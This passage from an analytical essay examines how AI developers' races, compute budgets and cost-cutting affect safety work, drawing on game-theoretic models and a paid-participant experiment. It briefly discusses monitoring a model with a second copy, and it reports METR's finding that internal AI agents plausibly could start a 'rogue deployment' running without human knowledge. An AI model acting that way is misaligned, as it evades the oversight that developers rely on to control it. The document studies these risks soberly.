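| Anthropic, 2025, from projections | About 60 per cent | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025, from its filing | At least 62 per cent | Research, model development, internal use and free users |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, from its filing | At least 73 per cent | Research, model development, internal use and free users |

Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. According to the reports, OpenAI was spreading its research costs over several years. Epoch AI guessed two years and doubled the research figure, so research and development came to $5 billion out of $6.8 billion, or 74 per cent. Without the doubling, the share would be 69 per cent, and with a three-year spread it would be 77 per cent. The figures come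 from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

Those figures presumably also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. That is a serious omission when estimating how much computing the world devotes to using OpenAI's models, but it matters less when assessing what OpenAI chose to do with its own compute.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and other uses in 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity rose more than fourfold that year, so computing for research grew even though its share fell. Half of the new total was about three times as much as three quarters of the old one.

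Anthropic's 60 per cent rests on projections from December 2025 that Epoch AI took from The Information, a technology news site. The bounds from the registration statement rest on financial accounts, but they cover more, because Gan subtracted the most that could have gone to paying customers and counted the rest as research, model development, internal use and free users. A large free service could therefore make Anthropic's research share look larger than it is. All these shares are measured in dollars instead of chips, and some of the research is safety research.

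Safety appears to be a small part of research. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on best-effort labels, that safety took about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026. Doubling that share would take only about 6 per cent of the compute used for other research.

Some of that research is itself work on cutting costs. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and similar work. Examples generated for distillation would count as artificial training data, but neither company publishes how much of its compute it uses to generate them.

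One comparison suggests that cheap models take a modest part of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's inexpensive model of 2024, took between 10^24 and 10^25 arithmetic operations, while training the full GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4o mini is a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4o at the low end of the ranges and a fifth at the high end. It leaves out experiments and any examples that a larger model generated for GPT-4o mini, so it is a lower limit on the compute used to develop the cheaper model.

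These figures suggest that capability research may compete with safety more than cost reduction does, at least for chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* argues that leads are so short that a company whose models stopped improving would struggle to keep its market advantage, which pushes it to build better ones. A developer that stopped cutting costs for six months might well spend the freed chips on its next model rather than on safety.

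### Whether cheaper running costs help safety work

Safety researchers also have to run the system, so they benefit when it becomes cheaper to run. The ten thousand hours of testing that cost $6 million at $600 an hour would cost $600,000 at $60. If safety researchers keep the same share of compute, halving the running cost doubles the number of experiments they can run.

Cutting running costs also makes monitoring cheaper. A developer can have a second copy of the model read everything the first one writes and flag dangerous steps. Reading costs less than writing because the model can process a whole text in one pass. Demirer and colleagues found that output tokens typically cost three times as much as input tokens. A monitor that reads every token and writes a brief verdict would add about a third to the cost of the text, or up to $200 an hour for the $600 system. At that price, many developers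 would check only a sample. If running costs fell tenfold, checking everything would cost $20 an hour.

Batching, better chips and properly implemented speculative decoding cut costs while leaving the model's behaviour essentially unchanged, so safety tests of the expensive system still apply. Distillation creates a different model, which may have lost some of the large one's safeguards. Lower precision and shorter reasoning also change the model, so the safety team has to repeat at least some of its tests. With shorter reasoning, a monitor also has less of the model's thinking to read.

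Cheaper testing can still come with less time to do it. Suppose the safety team spends a fixed monthly budget on running the system. If running costs fall by a factor of d each year, the amount of testing the team can afford in T years, measured in years' worth at the starting price, is

(d^T − 1) / ln d

For the system that starts at five times the engineer's wage, suppose a rival will release a similar one after six months whatever the developer does. Cutting costs tenfold a year gives the team 11 months' worth of testing before the rival's release, compared with less than 7 months' worth if the developer relies only on better chips, which cut costs 1.5-fold a year.

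The result reverses if no rival is close and the developer releases the system widely as soon as it costs no more than the engineer. At the tenfold rate, that happens after about 8 months, by which time the team has done 21 months' worth of testing. If only better chips lower the cost, it takes four years, and the team does nearly ten years' worth of testing. The formula also overstates the benefit of fast cost-cutting because it counts only compute, and cheaper experiments don't help researchers understand a surprising result any faster.

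Cost-cutting and safety work also require some of the same staff. An engineer who specialises in batching would probably not otherwise be studying deception in AI systems. But a researcher who knows how to change a model's behaviour through training could do either distillation or safety work, and a developer in a hurry for a cheaper product will want them on distillation.

Running more copies of the system can also bring the next model sooner. If the developer uses its savings to run twice as many copies on capability research, the safety team may have to start on a more dangerous system before it has finished with this one. The number of copies would then grow inside the company first, contrary to Ord's hope that a high price would keep it small.

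A developer could still cut the cost of its system, spend the savings on testing and delay release until the tests were finished, but it loses more revenue by waiting as the price falls. Another month of tests costs it some premium sales at $600 an hour, but at $100 it costs a month of sales to nearly every firm that employs engineers, and a rival may be ready to make those sales.

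## Judging how a close rival affects spending on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to study how a rival affects safety. Much of the later work on AI races starts from this model.

### How the follower limits the leader's safety

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could go without precautions. It also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

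Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning safely. The team values that outcome at 1 − e. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team, the follower, by a lead of D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just below s − D. Its expected payoff from doing so is about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

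s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have while staying in front, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. The leader could get back in front by cutting safety slightly, and the follower would respond in the same way. Both would keep cutting until the leader was at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, where the follower gains nothing by cutting further.

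Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the e in this result is the follower's, because the follower's temptation sets the limit. Even a leader with no enmity toward its rivals has to cut precautions to stay ahead of one that hates losing.

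### What the teams know about each other

The model's most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners on safety.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en).

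Putting e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 into the formulas for the three cases gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five | 80% | 86% | 83% |

A team that knows it is weak has a strong reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its follower is close. Teams that don't know anyone's capability can't react to either situation. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on the other parameters. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when teams know no one's capability, 33 per cent when they know only their own, and 42 per cent when they know everyone's.

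These are averages over all possible leads, and a leader that discovers it is far ahead can be safer. AI developers are somewhere between the second and third cases, since they can compare released models on public benchmarks but can only guess at what their rivals have in-house.

### Applying the model to the expensive window

The model doesn't include running costs, so applying it to the period when human-level AI is expensive is an inference that rests on two assumptions. The first is that developers are racing to offer a human-level system for less than a human wage, so the one with lower running costs is ahead. The second is that time spent on safety delays a developer in reaching that goal.

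If both hold, the lead can be converted into months. Suppose that taking every precaution would delay the cheap version by ten months. A two-month lead then corresponds to a D of 0.2. With e at 0.5, the leader does four months of safety work, which is longer than its lead because the follower also does two months. At e = 1, the follower does no safety work, and the leader does only two months, the length of its lead. With a six-month lead and e at 0.5, the leader could do all ten months of safety work.

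The first assumption is doubtful, because customers have tended to move to better models more than to cheaper ones. If the race is to build the next model, the same reasoning applies, except that the leader gives up safety work for capability research instead of cost reduction. The second assumption is sounder for distillation and shorter reasoning than for batching and new chips, because batching and new chips take few people away from safety. A given lead leaves time for more safety work when that work delays the cheap version less.

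The level of safety then depends heavily on enmity. If losing first place for a few months costs a developer only some sales, e might be 0.2, and a two-month lead would allow complete safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the leaders of the top companies genuinely believe the winner will in effect decide humanity's future. Someone who believes that and distrusts the rival would have an e close to 1, which would cut safety to about 0.2.

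Developers could lower enmity, e, by agreeing to share the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a pledge by every team to give away part of any enormous profit. If the teams pledge half and value the donations as highly as their own profits, effective enmity halves. In the example with a lead of 0.2, that raises safety from 0.4 to 0.8. If they consider the donations 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.64.

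The Armstrong model also has teams choose their safety level once, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies firms that can pause and resume.

### What expensive compute does to safety

A human-level system that needs a lot of compute will be hardest to work on when compute itself is expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked what the price of compute does to safety in a race. Their developers buy compute and split it between capability, which they call performance, and safety. If X_p is the compute for capability and X_s the compute for safety, then

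capability: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total capability. In the basic version, each developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), and a disaster caused by any developer hurts them all.

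When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. If two developers respond to cheaper compute by doubling both kinds of work, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When s starts at 4, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster, and the chance that both do is 64 per cent. With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, doubling both kinds of work lowers that chance to 59 per cent, because the extra capability creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. The chance rises to 68 per cent if θ is 0.5 instead.

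A chip shortage while human-level AI is expensive would therefore help safety only if danger grows quickly with capability. But if it does, the case for cutting costs to help safety research is less clear, because capability researchers get cheaper experiments too. The result can be more dangerous even if safety keeps its share of compute.

Jensen and colleagues also tried giving one developer cheaper compute than its rival. A large enough discount makes the outcome almost perfectly safe, because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured developer can focus on safety, but a small discount can make things worse. Helping a more cautious developer can also backfire, because a less cautious rival may cut corners to keep up. A developer that finds a way to halve the cost of running its system, and keeps the method secret, has in effect given itself a discount, though it may not be large enough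 to make the outcome safe.

The result for very large discounts assumes that the prize is fixed and that developers gain nothing from capability except a better chance of winning it. A company that could earn more with a stronger system would have a reason to keep improving it even without a rival. Jensen and colleagues found their results by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, and have not proved that they hold in general. They have some evidence that safety improves steadily with compute, but much less than there is for capability, and nobody has a good estimate of θ for a human-level system.

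### How the number of rivals matters

In the Armstrong model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the second-place team. Extra teams still make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the gap between first and second place. With n teams, that gap averages μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a second effect, on how each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, resources a firm devotes to speed improve its chance of reaching AGI first, while those it devotes to safety lower the risk of catastrophe but delay arrival. When the industry's total resources are fixed, dividing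 them among more firms shifts a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Above a critical number of firms, all the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for each of them. In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a starker result. If a disaster would be equally bad for racers and non-racers, its size does not affect the decision to race, and rivals behave as if the risk didn't exist.

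More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on both speed and safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A fall in running costs lets every firm do more with its chips, so it could help safety in an industry of two developers and harm it in an industry of ten.

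More rivals don't make things worse in every model. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), players compete through a risky activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears with two competitors, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks. The models give more consistent results on the danger of having any close competitor than on the effect of adding more.

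The developer of the first human-level system will probably have several close competitors, so buying or merging with the nearest one would gain it only the time until the next one caught up.

### When customers and courts reward safety

All of these models treat safety as something that slows a developer down, but safety can also help sell the product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the ordinary economic reasons for a company to make safe products. Customers who know a product is dangerous pay less for it or buy another one. An accident damages the company's reputation and may lead to lawsuits or stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years has good reason to avoid this. Its employees may also care about what the product does to other people.

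Being first may also matter less than the race models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that a later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. If those advantages are large, companies have little reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Askell and colleagues also doubt that AI development has a finish line. Companies may instead be competing indefinitely to stay ahead. In that case, speed would still help when the gap is small, but losing a single month would matter less.

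Jensen and colleagues' model allows for this, because θ can be low or even negative if only safe systems sell well. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they drove well and were safe. Similarly, a firm paying $600 an hour for an AI engineer would want to know that the AI wouldn't delete its database.

These incentives depend on whether customers can see the danger, and whether the harm falls on them or costs the company money in some other way. Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, concluded that the incentives are probably weaker for AI than in other industries. A customer can't inspect a neural network and judge how likely it is to fail. Some of the harm also falls on people who didn't buy the product, just as faulty car brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver.

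*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a similar distinction. It argues that for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead companies to spend heavily on safety, which is often hard to separate from making a better product. But it also argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous abilities. Competition during the window could therefore lead developers to spend more on preventing everyday failures, such as deleted files, and less on preventing the system from deceiving them or helping someone build a weapon. A developer's total safety budget could grow without adding much protection against catastrophe.

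### An experiment with paid participants

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a race in which players can copy strategies that have been doing well. A player who ignores safety moves faster but may suffer a setback and lose everything. Unsafe play takes over if the final prize is near and large compared with what players earn on the way, unless the risk of a setback is very high. If the prize is far off, the earnings along the way matter more and safe play becomes dominant. By that reasoning, a developer a few weeks from making human-level AI affordable would be more tempted to neglect safety than one with years of sales at a premium price ahead of it.

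When unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and the prize is near, everyone does better if they all play safe, provided the risk of a setback is above 33 per cent. But unsafe play still spreads when the risk is anywhere below about 78 per cent, so between those two levels players end up playing unsafely even though it is worse for all of them.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a similar race with real people. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They played at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

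If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were tiny compared with the prize of 100 points, worth £2, for the player who had gone furthest by the end. Players who tied got 50 each. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

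Under the rules, a game lasts nine rounds on average. In a game of that length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and expects about 99 points, even in the 90 per cent group. But if both always choose Unsafe in that group, they expect about 7 points each. In the 10 per cent group, two players who always choose Unsafe expect 61 points each, slightly more than if both always chose Safe, so only the other groups faced a dilemma.

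Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and about 56 per cent of the time in the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis excluded players' first-round choices. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions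 had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

Paid participants are only a rough proxy for firms. They played for about £2 in a session of about 20 minutes, and 44 per cent of those analysed were from South Africa. A company has lawyers, a board and employees who may object, and it has far more to lose. The setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the disaster in the Armstrong model hurts everyone. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without one. It does show that some people take large risks to win a race even when they alone would bear the consequences.

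The firmest result is that participants copied each other. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, and a rival's Safe choice made a Safe reply more likely. But participants saw each other's choices after every round, while AI developers see their rivals' releases and little of the safety work behind them. A developer could easily mistake a careful rival for a reckless one and cut its own precautions in response.

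## Judging when rivals would slow down together

If developers copy each other, they could copy restraint as well as recklessness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would both slow down. In their model, each firm can change speed at any moment in response to the other. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means deliberately slowing so that safety work can keep up.

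Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once either firm goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the probability per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

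A unit of progress raises a firm's own profit by a proportion α and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion β, so when both firms advance by one unit, each gains α − β. Suppose one unit is a month's progress at full speed, α is 5 per cent and β is 3 per cent. If both firms race for a month, each firm's profit rises by 2 per cent.

### When pacing pays as well as racing

Suppose the firms are tied and exactly at the safety threshold. If both pace, they advance at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β), and they face no hazard. If both race, their profits grow at the full α − β, but a catastrophe may end them. A stream of profit that starts at 1 and grows steadily is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, and a constant hazard works like extra discounting. With r as the discount rate, the two choices are worth

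pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Here λ is the effective hazard. The actual hazard may rise as the firms get further above the threshold, and λ is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and the joint gain is 2 per cent a month, they give up 1 per cent a month, so pacing is worthwhile when the effective hazard is at least 1 per cent a month. Faster safety progress lowers this threshold, to 0.5 per cent a month when g is 0.75.

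A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to a chance of about 16 per cent over 18 months. Firms that put the hazard at roughly 0.3 per cent a month, or 5 per cent over the same period, would rather race. But these firms count only their own lost profits, and firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would slow down at a lower hazard.

### Why both firms may race anyway

The firms may still race when the condition is met, because neither can bring about joint pacing alone. If one of two tied firms slows down and the other keeps racing, the hazard stays the same. A firm that is slightly ahead can hold the hazard down by slowing, but only until its rival catches up. Meanwhile, it loses the full α on each unit of progress it forgoes, because the rival advances either way. Slowing against a rival that always races is therefore worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α, which is 2.5 per cent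 a month in the example.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone. In the example, the hazard can fall into three regions:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 1% a month | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing from a tie at the threshold |
| 1% to 2.5% a month | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 2.5% a month | Pacing, but not racing whatever the rival does |

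The two firms cannot sustain pacing in the low region because either could break away and race. The firm that did so would face the same hazard as in a joint race and earn at least as much.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a leader at the threshold whose rival is a little behind. If the rival will always race, the leader gets 0.345 from racing on and 0.340 from slowing until the rival catches up. If the rival would pace after catching up, slowing is worth about 0.370 to the leader by the same formulas. Both firms would do better by pacing, but racing is the better choice for a leader that expects its rival to race regardless.

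Two firms can support pacing by agreeing to pace until either one races, and then to race forever. The threat to race is believable in the middle region, because racing is the best reply there to a rival that races.

Firms will also pace themselves only if safety research is not too far behind. If they are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and they lose growth while existing systems remain dangerous. If the gap is large enough, they would rather race forever. A developer that already has a human-level system nobody knows how to make safe may be in that position.

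### Systems that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep each new system hidden for a fixed period L before releasing it. One firm can then race while its rival believes both are pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the first firm has a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps if both then race. If systems stay hidden for six months and g is 0.5, the lead is three months of full-speed progress. The gap between the best public models is less than two months.

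L is probably longer while human-level AI is expensive. A developer with a cheap human-level system would want to sell it soon, but one whose system costs five times an engineer's wage would lose fewer customers by keeping it in-house. Developers already use their best models internally for weeks or months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it.

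In the middle region, pacing holds only if L is below some limit. The table applies the model's formulas to the example, with a discount rate of 3 per cent a month and a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Hazard a month | Longest pause that tied firms would accept while safety catches up | Longest hidden period at which pacing still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 2 months | 3 months |
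| 1.2% | 5 months | 7 months |
| 1.5% | 10 months | 18 months |
| 2% | 16 months | 46 months |

Six weeks of secrecy would not break an agreement in any of these cases. But the $600 system would stay too expensive for about eight months. If its developer hid it for that long, pacing would fail at a hazard of 1.2 per cent but survive at 1.5 per cent.

These limits are probably too generous, because the model assumes that a hidden system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. A real developer could use the system for research and extend its lead, and the system could be dangerous before release. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal AI models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents used inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously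 without human knowledge.

That exercise also resembles the remedy that Fudenberg and Koh suggest, in which an outside evaluator placed in each firm tracks its internal progress. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored their models and how fast they were progressing. But a single exercise doesn't shorten L by much, because a rival would need regular reports that arrive soon enough for it to respond.

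Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. Teams in their model can use the information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas firms that can change speed can also use it to slow down when a rival does. Even then, faster news doesn't always help, although news can also travel too slowly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart once they stop. Both may race forever if news of a stop takes too long to arrive, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival followed.

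They then suppose that each firm suspects the other will never stop. When news of what the other is doing arrives slowly, two firms may still both stop at an agreed moment, because each would lose a lot by waiting to check. If news arrives somewhat faster, each loses little by waiting, so both wait for proof and the agreement collapses. If it arrives much faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile. In one example, each firm sees about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Both firms can stop at once if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and stopping first is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.56. In between, both race until disaster.

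### How much competition speeds up development

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing laboratories go than they would under a common rule. It models a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory's compute doubles every six months. More capable models also speed up research, which by the end of the period is ten times as fast for the same compute.

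Danger comes both from having a capable system in use, which adds risk every month, and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows, which adds risk with each unit of progress. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both:

hazard = (h + k × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

In this formula, h is the danger of having the current system, k is the danger of each unit of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of ordinary safety work adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at any given capability and pace to 36 per cent of what it would otherwise be. Slowing down lets the laboratories reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes them to the danger at that level for more months.

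Three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research. Each laboratory has some value if no catastrophe happens, and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving earlier slightly improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize. For example, a two-month lead over two rivals who are tied with each other raises it from 33 to about 37 per cent. The common rule sets the same research share for all three laboratories, chosen to maximise their total payoff.

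| Case | Compute share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The gap is large because a laboratory that delays alone loses more, and reduces the hazard less, than when all three delay under a common rule. Arriving a month later lowers its expected payoff by about 0.25 per cent through discounting and 2.5 per cent through worse odds of winning the prize. Its delay also reduces only its own third of the industry's hazard. It will therefore accept the delay only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total hazard over the takeoff by at least about 0.083, three times its 2.75 per cent loss. Under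 a common rule, nobody's odds change and the laboratories count the whole reduction in hazard, so a cut of 0.0025 is enough.

How much of the gap in the chance of catastrophe is due to the contest for the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap. If each laboratory is first made to count all the hazard its research creates, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 per cent of the original gap. The average of the two estimates is about 65 per cent. Neither cause alone produces such a fast race, because ignoring most of the hazard increases the reward for arriving early.

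One laboratory's restraint has a weak effect. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. This drop is 27 per cent of the reduction from a common rule.

Requiring more safety research also reduces the risk much less without a common rule on speed. If every laboratory must give safety 25 per cent of its compute instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories put all their remaining compute into capability research. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the chance to 4.1 per cent. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House accord of September 2026, which commits companies to safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

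### How far to trust the models

Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75 per cent from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. The group offered them "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose a 50 per cent research share. The calculation can therefore show how much a common rule would change if laboratories race, but not whether they will race.

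If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8 per cent, but the contest explains only 44 per cent of the gap on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 per cent, laboratories would move at the assumed speed even without a contest, because they discount the future and neglect the shared hazard.

The 69 months depend even more on the assumed value of safety research. The AI Futures Project estimated that outside risk assessments, with a government limit on each company's risk, could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 per cent. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applied that figure to a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. At that rate, 69 months of research would cut the hazard of a given system nearly 400-fold. Gan acknowledges that nobody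 has measured this productivity. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories.

Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs. Laboratories that used 25 per cent of their compute for safety and 75 per cent for capability research would have none left to serve customers, and no company that depends on sales could do that for long. The lost sales would be a reason to do less research, so the 53.6 per cent figure may understate what a safety requirement would achieve. But better models bring in more revenue, which is a reason to do more research.

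Fudenberg and Koh's model has a different gap, because it treats the speed of safety progress as fixed. Firms in the model can't raise g by spending more on safety, although a developer with a human-level system could use it to do that. If the extra work raised g from 0.5 to 0.75, the hazard needed to make pacing worthwhile would halve. But both firms would benefit from work that only one paid for, so each might leave it to the other.

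The two models also seem to disagree about very dangerous races. In the earlier example, racing stops being an equilibrium at a risk of 2.5 per cent a month. Gan's laboratories still race at a 75 per cent risk over 18 months, which averages nearly 8 per cent a month. The size of the prize explains part of the difference. Gan's laboratories also choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so none can slow down on condition that the others follow. The 18-month figure therefore applies to rivals that cannot respond to each other. Laboratories that could see and match each other's restraint might do better, even without a common rule.

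### What carries over to cutting costs

Neither model includes the cost of running a system. An agreement to pace capability would leave developers free to compete on cost, and might encourage them to. The simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. One drawback the group lists is that people would keep finding ways to run the models more efficiently. With no next model to train, a developer would have more reason to put its engineers on that work, and the period when human-level AI is expensive would end sooner. Safety researchers would have more time before the next system arrived, but less before the current one came into wide use.

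Lower running costs would also make an agreement harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that pause development while their stocks of compute keep growing. With more compute, a country that secretly resumes development can catch up sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In the paper's example, a rival would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. Cooperation stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A follower six months behind, but with as much compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. Getting more work from the same chips would shorten these times too, at least where developers use their models for research.

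The condition for pacing can apply to cost reduction when cheaper systems are more dangerous, for instance because many more copies run or because distillation removes safeguards. The joint gain α − β is then what both firms earn by cutting costs together. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models a similar case, in which progress lowers each firm's production costs but also risks disaster. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the firms stop after cutting costs by 40 to 44 per cent, because each further cut adds proportionally less to profit.

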